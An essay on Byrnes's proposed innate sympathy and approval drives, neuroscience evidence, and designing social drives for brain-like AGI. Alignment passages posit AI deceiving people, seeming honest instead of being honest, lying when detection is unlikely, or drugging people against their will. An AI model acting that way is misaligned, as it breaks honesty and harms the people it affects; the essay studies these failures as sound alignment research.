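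In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes adds that the brain probably uses different groups of cells for friends and for enemies, but that the two rewards in each row come from the same circuit. If so, a designer could leave out schadenfreude fairly easily but couldn't separate sympathy from approval just by removing a part.

Sympathy Reward explains both why people help suffering friends and why they look away. In the example above, you can escape a reward of −4 by relieving your friend's pain or by thinking about something else. You can also persuade yourself that she is fine, that she doesn't matter or that she deserves it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, and that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate. Approval would also explain why people often feel better after helping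 than they did before they noticed the problem, since Sympathy Reward alone would only bring them back from −4 to 0.

Byrnes also uses Sympathy Reward to explain a pattern in how people assign blame. Someone who helps a little with a problem often gets more criticism than someone who ignores it. He thinks people learn from experience that those with strong sympathy make good friends, and that they can judge a person's sympathy only by watching that person deal with someone who is suffering. They therefore see someone who helps briefly and leaves as callous, but have no basis for judging someone who never came.

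Approval Reward is meant to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. For example, a 13-year-old will copy the clothes of 17-year-olds but not those of 40-year-olds. Since the circuit also responds to imagined people, you can get a small reward by imagining how impressed your friends would be to see you now. Byrnes thinks this is the basis of pride, and guesses that some people do it thousands of times a day.

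Byrnes used to think people most want the approval of those they admire. He now thinks they most want it from people who make the stakes feel high, provided those people aren't enemies. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because meeting someone you admire is usually exciting. A boss you like only mildly is a better test, and Byrnes thinks most people would still react strongly to that boss's praise.

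### What each part rests on

The evidence for different parts of the proposal varies a lot in kind and quality.

| Part | Main support |
|---|---|
| Detectors for people | Neuroscience and animal behavior |
| Predictors that respond to absent people | Neuroscience, and everyday reactions such as fear of an unseen spider |
| The echo, including the shift of attention and the pause in learning | Elimination of alternatives |
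| The friend-or-enemy setting | Everyday behavior, and animals that help some companions and attack others |
| The effect of stakes | Introspection and everyday behavior |
| Approval as a product of the same circuit | Everyday behavior, and the appeal of a simpler theory |

Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and predictors, which he describes as "rock-solid" in his mind. He feels "pretty good" about the echo and calls his accounts of particular drives "oversimplified at best".

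The argument for the echo is that genes can't label the concept "Zoe is stressed", and that through ordinary learning your brain would soon stop treating her stress like your own. Some special mechanism must therefore read your concepts of feelings when they apply to her. Introspection can't do much to support or refute this because, as Byrnes points out, people rarely notice shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second.

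An argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible alternative, and a simpler rule might explain much of the same behavior. Smiles could be innately pleasant and crying innately unpleasant, as in Blair's model of how children learn not to hurt people, with the reverse being true for enemies. Byrnes accepts that something like this could explain why rats choose to help other rats, since they may simply like the sound of a happy squeak.

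People's reactions to a friend who smiles bravely after a death in the family could help distinguish the two explanations. The echo should make her smile painful to anyone who knows about the death. Under the simpler rule, the smile should be pleasant until the observer learns that such smiles are often followed by crying. Researchers could therefore test young children who understand that the friend is sad but have seen few brave smiles.

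### Empathy without a special circuit

Some writers think that empathy needs no dedicated circuit. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that it "arises by default" from the way mammalian brains learn. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate the value of new ones from their similarity to familiar ones. A friend being hugged is similar to you being hugged, so your brain gives it some of the same value. Evolution could then adjust this basic empathy, for example by weakening it toward rivals.

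Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains are good at learning to distinguish similar things that have different consequences. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like one don't automatically like the other. Likewise, watching your friend eat lunch doesn't fill your stomach. Suppose a baby initially values seeing someone else hugged at 5 because it resembles being hugged, and this value halves each time the baby sees a hug and feels nothing. After five hugs, the value is below 0.2.

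Byrnes agrees that thinking about your own happiness and a friend's happiness uses some of the same neurons, and his circuit relies on this overlap. He and Millidge disagree about what stops the brain from correcting the mistake. Byrnes thinks learning pauses while the echo is active. When he pressed Millidge on this, Millidge also suggested that some additional mechanism might preserve empathy, though Byrnes found this vague. So they disagree less than the titles of their posts imply.

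A reader of Byrnes's post defended the view that concern for others is entirely learned. On this view, young children do better when the people around them are happy, so they learn to care about those people. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits that no longer serve them. For example, he didn't drive as a child because it was illegal, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. The reader replied that being nice still benefits people in almost every environment, so they have no reason to stop. This is a good explanation of kindness toward people who can return it, but a poorer one of sorrow for strangers who will never know about it, unless people fail to distinguish those strangers from everyone else.

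*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that people model others' emotions with the same circuits that read their own, so empathy is on by default for anyone they see as similar to themselves. Byrnes's rule depends on friendliness instead. To compare the two, researchers could measure how people react to setbacks suffered by a rival of their own age, background and profession and by a friend who differs from them in all three. If similarity matters most, they should empathize more with the rival than with the friend.

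### Enemies, debts and fashion crimes

Under the rule, a soldier who finds an enemy in agony should be pleased, but some soldiers feel sorry for him and give him water. Byrnes has suggested that when someone seems to be both friend and enemy, we switch rapidly between the two views depending on what we notice about them. The soldier might see an enemy when he notices the uniform, then a friend when he notices the frightened face. This is plausible, but unless researchers can separately measure whether the soldier sees a friend or an enemy, it could explain any reaction after the fact.

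Gratitude that feels like a debt is also hard to explain, because the rule has no term for what one person owes another. If a friend does you a favor and is happy to have helped, the rule produces only pleasure, yet many people feel uneasy until they have repaid it. Many would probably still feel uneasy even if they were sure that the friend wanted nothing back, so imagining the friend's disappointment probably doesn't fully explain the unease.

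A different objection, from a reader, is that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already understand it as a sign that you value honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Sympathy for victims could have led people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

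Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. From many such conflicts, everyone learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can then use this pattern to show that she shares Doris's love of baggy jeans, by mocking someone in tight ones. The reader found this plausible, but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

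That is the largest gap in the proposal. Byrnes thinks people become friends partly by being associated with good things, even simple ones like food, but in June 2026 he wrote that the details were "still a mystery" to him. One possible explanation comes from the recalibration theory of anger, in which someone moves toward "enemy" by giving your welfare less weight than you expect. It would fit Alice and Beth's argument, but not the wounded soldier.

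### What building it would take

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes describes three ingredients for putting these drives into a brain-like AGI. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions, with labels that code outside the learned model can read. The AI could learn these concepts from human-like emotions of its own, as people do. Alternatively, it could learn them by watching a large amount of video, and programmers would then look inside it for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans toward the second method.

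But labels create a dilemma similar to the problem with the gosling's frozen predictor. If programmers keep training the AI on new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes has no solution he is happy with.

The second ingredient is to make the AI use these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about people. Here he would follow the brain fairly closely. Programmers can already build good detectors for faces and speech, and they could also reward the AI for paying attention to people.

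The third is experience that triggers the rewards. Watching videos could train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. To train Approval Reward, the AI would have to talk with people who respond to what it does. Programmers could choose whose approval counts.

Byrnes would probably always keep the friendliness setting above zero, so that schadenfreude and provocation never arise. In the earlier example, changing the rival's friendliness from −0.6 to 0.6 turns a reward of +3 into −3. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough for an AI to stand up to bullies without spite. But an AI that had never felt spite might be unable to recognize it in others, because the echo depends on its own feelings, so he considers allowing a little spite, perhaps only during training.

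An AI rewarded when people approve of it may learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. Byrnes hopes to avoid this by also giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion. He thinks such a dislike led him to take pride in his own honesty, but he is unsure of the mechanism.

### How much sympathy, and for whom

Byrnes doesn't know how strong Sympathy Reward should be. If it were strong enough to outweigh everything else, the AI might strap people to tables and give them heroin, because that would maximize their pleasure. If it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. He argues that some range in between should make sympathy matter without letting it dominate, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

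A safe strength for sympathy may depend on how much power the AI has. Suppose drugging a person against their will produces 10 units of pleasure, and a sympathy strength of 0.1 turns this into 1 unit of reward for the AI. Suppose also that imagining people's disapproval reduces its reward by 50, however many people it drugs. With 20 people in reach, the AI would gain 20 and lose 50, so it would leave them alone. With 100 people, it would gain 100 and lose 50, so it would drug them. This particular problem would disappear if the penalty for disapproval also grew with the number of people, so a designer would need to know how both rewards add up across people. There is little human evidence about this, because few people have ever been able to affect so many others at once.

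The other open setting is who counts as a person. People's detectors reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. Byrnes's instinct is to tune an AI's detectors to humans only and rely on human concern for animals to protect animals. Animals would then have only as much protection as people chose to ask for.

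Good detectors wouldn't be a permanent fix, because an AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive as a person to look away. It could avoid a reward of −4 by staying out of hospitals, or by ceasing to think of the patients as people. Byrnes credits approval, anxiety and love with keeping humans from doing this more often. A designer who copied only the rule for sympathy would leave those out.

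## What circuit studies add, and how much detail a designer needs

Byrnes's rule for compassion leaves some important settings unspecified. Neuroscientists may be unable to determine these settings even after they find the cells that carry out the rule, because many different circuits can produce the same behavior, and even a complete description of a circuit can leave people unsure what it does.

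### Many circuits for one behavior

In lobsters, a small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives muscles of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire one after another in a steady rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precise the properties of this circuit have to be to produce the rhythm. They built a computer model with one neuron of each kind and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the third in six. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths, and the other three had six. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

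They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst of firing. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2 percent, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Someone who knew only the rhythm could therefore have inferred the strength of one synapse and very little about the other six.

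Knowing only the synapses would not have been enough either, because circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later modeling study that started from 100 circuits with different settings but similar output, changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the neurons themselves.

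Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real animals vary. Their doubt matters less to a designer, who could use any circuit that works. But model circuits that behave alike in one condition might behave differently in another. Prinz and colleagues point out that a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals in the body change how its neurons behave, which could rule out many of the 452,516 model circuits. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current can reveal differences between circuits that seem identical.

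Prairie voles provide an example with a social drive. They are among the few mammals that form lasting bonds with their mates, and earlier experiments suggested that these bonds depend on the hormone oxytocin. According to the recent review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, infusing oxytocin into the brains of female voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this.

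Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to create three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each vole lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week. The researchers then tethered the partner and a stranger in different places and let the vole move freely between them for three hours. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with the strangers. Like normal voles, they were also more aggressive toward strangers than partners, except for the males of one line, which showed no clear difference.

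The receptor did matter for raising young. Mothers without it weaned fewer pups per litter, and the pups weighed less, perhaps because the mothers released less milk.

The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected other receptors too, or voles that grow up without the oxytocin receptor may develop another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a review that discusses this result, calls the receptor "genetically dispensable" for pair bonding, but normal voles may still use it to bond.

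A designer who had made oxytocin part of the specification for attachment would have included something attachment doesn't need. However, the test doesn't show that the two kinds of vole have the same drive. A week is long enough for normal voles to bond, so a single test at the end of it wouldn't show whether one kind bonds more slowly or loses the bond sooner, and a designer would need to know both.

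### A complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works when engineers already fully understand it. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had already photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything that happened inside it, which nobody can do with a human brain. The three "behaviors" they studied were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

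First they removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any game might use, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from this result that some are specific to Donkey Kong.

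Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although their function wasn't directly related to brightness. Other methods correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but they explained little of how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways. Their choice of behaviors also limited what they could learn, because starting a game involves many operations at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

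In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should usually analyze an animal's behavior carefully before looking for the circuit behind it. By analogy, someone can understand chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Biologists know every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but can still only partly explain how those neurons produce its behavior.

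Krakauer and colleagues also criticize claims about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees someone else do it. Some researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention, without independently testing whether it understood anything. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about compassion. Neurons that respond both to your own pain and to a friend's would fit the echo in Byrnes's circuit, but they wouldn't show that your friend's pain is unpleasant to you or that you would do anything about it.

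This is a good argument for studying behavior first, but it doesn't make circuit studies unnecessary, and Krakauer and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their view, behavioral work provides understanding, and experiments on neurons test what causes what. Even very careful behavioral work can leave two reward functions that fit the behavior equally well, as it did with the company reward and the parting reward. Researchers then need another kind of evidence.

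### The need for company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied the need for company in mice through both behavior and circuits, so we can compare what each contributed. They separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent interacting with its sister. This rebound began within hours and stopped growing after about five days. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

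Isolated mice did not seem more anxious than other mice or investigate objects more, so the rebound seems specific to social contact. Its strength varied greatly among the six strains tested.

Liu and colleagues then tested which senses a mouse uses to detect company. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain had similar rebounds. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, which let sound and smell through, rebounded about as much as mice kept completely alone. Mice that could not detect certain pheromones also behaved normally.

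Touch was different. Mice given a touch-dampening drug just before a reunion took longer to satisfy their need for contact. In another experiment, inspired by Harlow's cloth mothers, isolated mice ran through a tunnel 30 times. If the tunnel was lined with soft cloth, they later spent less time with their companion than before, but a bare tunnel had no such effect.

Mice born without some of their touch neurons had a smaller rebound than normal mice. If touch only satisfied the need, we might expect these mice to be lonelier. The need may depend on losing contact that a mouse could previously feel, or contact may be less rewarding for these mice.

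These experiments involved drugs and genetic changes, but the researchers measured only what the mice did. The results already suggest much of a functional specification, in which a need rises to a ceiling while the mouse is alone and falls when it feels soft touch. They don't specify how the need produces reward. Two possible rules are:

relief reward = need before − need after

loneliness penalty = −(1 − γ) × need after

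Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a mouse has reached the maximum need of 10. Joining its sister would reduce the need to 0 in one step. Under the relief reward, joining her now is worth 10, and waiting one step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the loneliness penalty, joining her now is worth 0, and waiting one step is worth −0.1 × 10 = −1. Joining her now is better by 1 in both cases. The two rules always produce the same preferences at this discount factor, because they differ only by potential-based shaping.

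However, they describe different experiences of being alone. Under the relief reward, solitude is unpleasant only while the need is growing, and becomes neutral when the need reaches its ceiling. Under the loneliness penalty, it stays unpleasant until the mouse has company.

The circuit experiments give some evidence about which is right. In the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, Liu and colleagues found one group of neurons that was active when a mouse was alone and another that was active when it was reunited with its sister. They then used light to activate each group separately. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact, and the mice avoided places where those neurons were activated. Mice preferred places where the light activated the reunion neurons, and activating those neurons also reduced the rebound in isolated mice.

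The isolation neurons stayed active for hours while a mouse was alone, and were still active after days. Since mice avoided having them activated, solitude probably stays unpleasant, which fits the loneliness penalty better than the relief reward. But the mice might have been avoiding only a brief unpleasant feeling when the light came on. Reunion may also be pleasant in itself, so the real rule could combine a penalty for solitude with a reward for company.

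The researchers also activated two of the isolation neurons' outgoing pathways separately. Activating one made mice avoid a place without changing how much they ate or interacted with others. Activating the other reduced eating without causing avoidance or affecting social behavior. The unpleasantness of loneliness therefore seems separable from its effect on appetite.

It is less clear why the unpleasantness alone didn't make mice seek company. They may have learned that company didn't stop it, since the researchers controlled the light. Or isolation may trigger social behavior directly, without the mouse pursuing a reward. In that case, a designer who attributed all the behavior to reward would make the reward too strong.

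Not all of these findings would change a designer's code:

| Finding | Main evidence | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|
| The need grows with time alone, up to a limit | Behavior | Add a variable that rises to a ceiling |
| Soft touch reduces the need, while sound and smell aren't enough | Behavior | Use touch as a trigger |
| Solitude seems to stay unpleasant | Circuit | Prefer the loneliness penalty |
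| Unpleasantness and loss of appetite use separate pathways | Circuit | Include one without the other |
| Cloth activates only some of the reunion neurons | Circuit | Look for another trigger |
| Different genes are active in the two groups of neurons | Circuit | None |

The cloth result may be the most useful. A designer who knew only about the tunnel experiment might build a machine whose need for company could be satisfied by cloth alone. Running through the cloth tunnel quieted more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons but activated only about 35 percent of the reunion neurons. The other reunion neurons may respond to something about a companion that cloth lacks. Liu and colleagues also report that the neurons responded specifically to isolation and reunion, and that meeting an unfamiliar female did not have the same effect. This may be because the brain registers whose touch it is,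 or because mice touch strangers less.

These findings apply to adult female mice, and one of the two most closely studied strains showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. The trigger in humans is probably broader, since a phone call from a friend can ease loneliness without touch.

### When rules that agree come apart

The programmers of a brain-like AGI have to write a rule, so a list of cells or genes is useful to them only as evidence about that rule. This is the argument for stopping at a functional specification.

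The main objection is that rules that produce the same behavior in humans may produce different behavior in a powerful AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting caught would give him a reward of −100 and that he sees a 10 percent chance of it. The expected penalty is then 10, so he won't tell a lie that would gain him 5. Another person might avoid the same lie because thinking of themselves as a liar gives them a reward of −10, whether or not anyone finds out.

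Suppose an AI is so capable that its chance of getting caught is one in a million. The first rule gives an expected penalty of 0.0001, so the AI lies, while the second still gives a penalty of 10, so it tells the truth. People are rarely that sure of getting away with something, so their ordinary behavior provides little evidence about which rule they follow.

Byrnes presents the problem as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, who both represent his views. The optimist points out that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by deceiving it, so this kind of pride doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught. The pessimist replies that such pride may last only if real people sometimes show approval or disapproval, since people can start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power.

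The optimist answers that researchers could look for the mechanism that makes pride need this occasional contact with reality, and that the mechanism might have a setting a designer could change. The pessimist doubts this and suspects that the need has deeper causes. Historians and psychologists can study how often power corrupts people, but a designer couldn't learn from their findings whether the cause is an adjustable setting or something any similar learner would share. To find out, researchers would need to know how the mechanism works, though not necessarily which cells it uses.

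Circuit experiments can help with this problem because they can put an animal in a state it would never normally be in. When Liu and colleagues activated the isolation neurons in mice that had company, they separated the signal for loneliness from being alone. An experiment like this can distinguish between rules that produce the same behavior in ordinary life. But it changes only one signal at a time, and researchers can't do the same to healthy people to find out how they would behave with a superintelligent AI's power.

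### A few drives or hundreds

Designers also have to decide how many drives to specify. In his debate with the reader who emphasized curiosity and empowerment, Byrnes imagined ranking all the innate reactions behind human social emotions by importance. He was very open to the possibility that the first two or three would reproduce the most important parts of human social instincts and the other 500 would be subtle details. He was more skeptical that a single circuit explains everything, partly because he thinks eye contact and disgust each have dedicated circuitry.

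A ranking of drives by importance would depend on the circumstances. A mild reluctance to stare at strangers makes little difference to most people's lives, but in a machine that could watch everyone at once, it might provide much of the protection for people's privacy. A designer who kept only the drives that matter most among humans could leave it out without noticing.

One way to find out which details matter is to vary all of them, as Prinz and colleagues did with the lobster circuit. Programmers could remove each of the 500 small drives in turn, raise a simulated agent without it, and see what changed, which would take 500 training runs. But one drive might compensate for the loss of another, as other hormones might do in voles without the oxytocin receptor. Testing every pair would take 124,750 runs, and even then the programmers would see only how agents behaved in situations the programmers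 had thought to simulate.

A designer who copied a whole brain would not have to choose what to include. Jonas and Kording could run the games on their simulated processor even though their analyses did not explain how it worked. Similarly, an accurate simulation of a human brain would include all its small drives, even those nobody had identified. But it would also include the capacity for cruelty, and removing that would require understanding how the brain works, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

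In their roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues expect that solving the problem through biophysically detailed simulation is many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. They also warn that studying only what the brain computes, or only its algorithms, could miss details crucial for safety. They therefore recommend working at all of Marr's levels and copying beneficial properties selectively. This is sensible advice for a long research program, but the programmers in Byrnes's scenario, whose rivals may be only months behind, would probably have to start with the few main drives and choose which of the smaller ones to test first.
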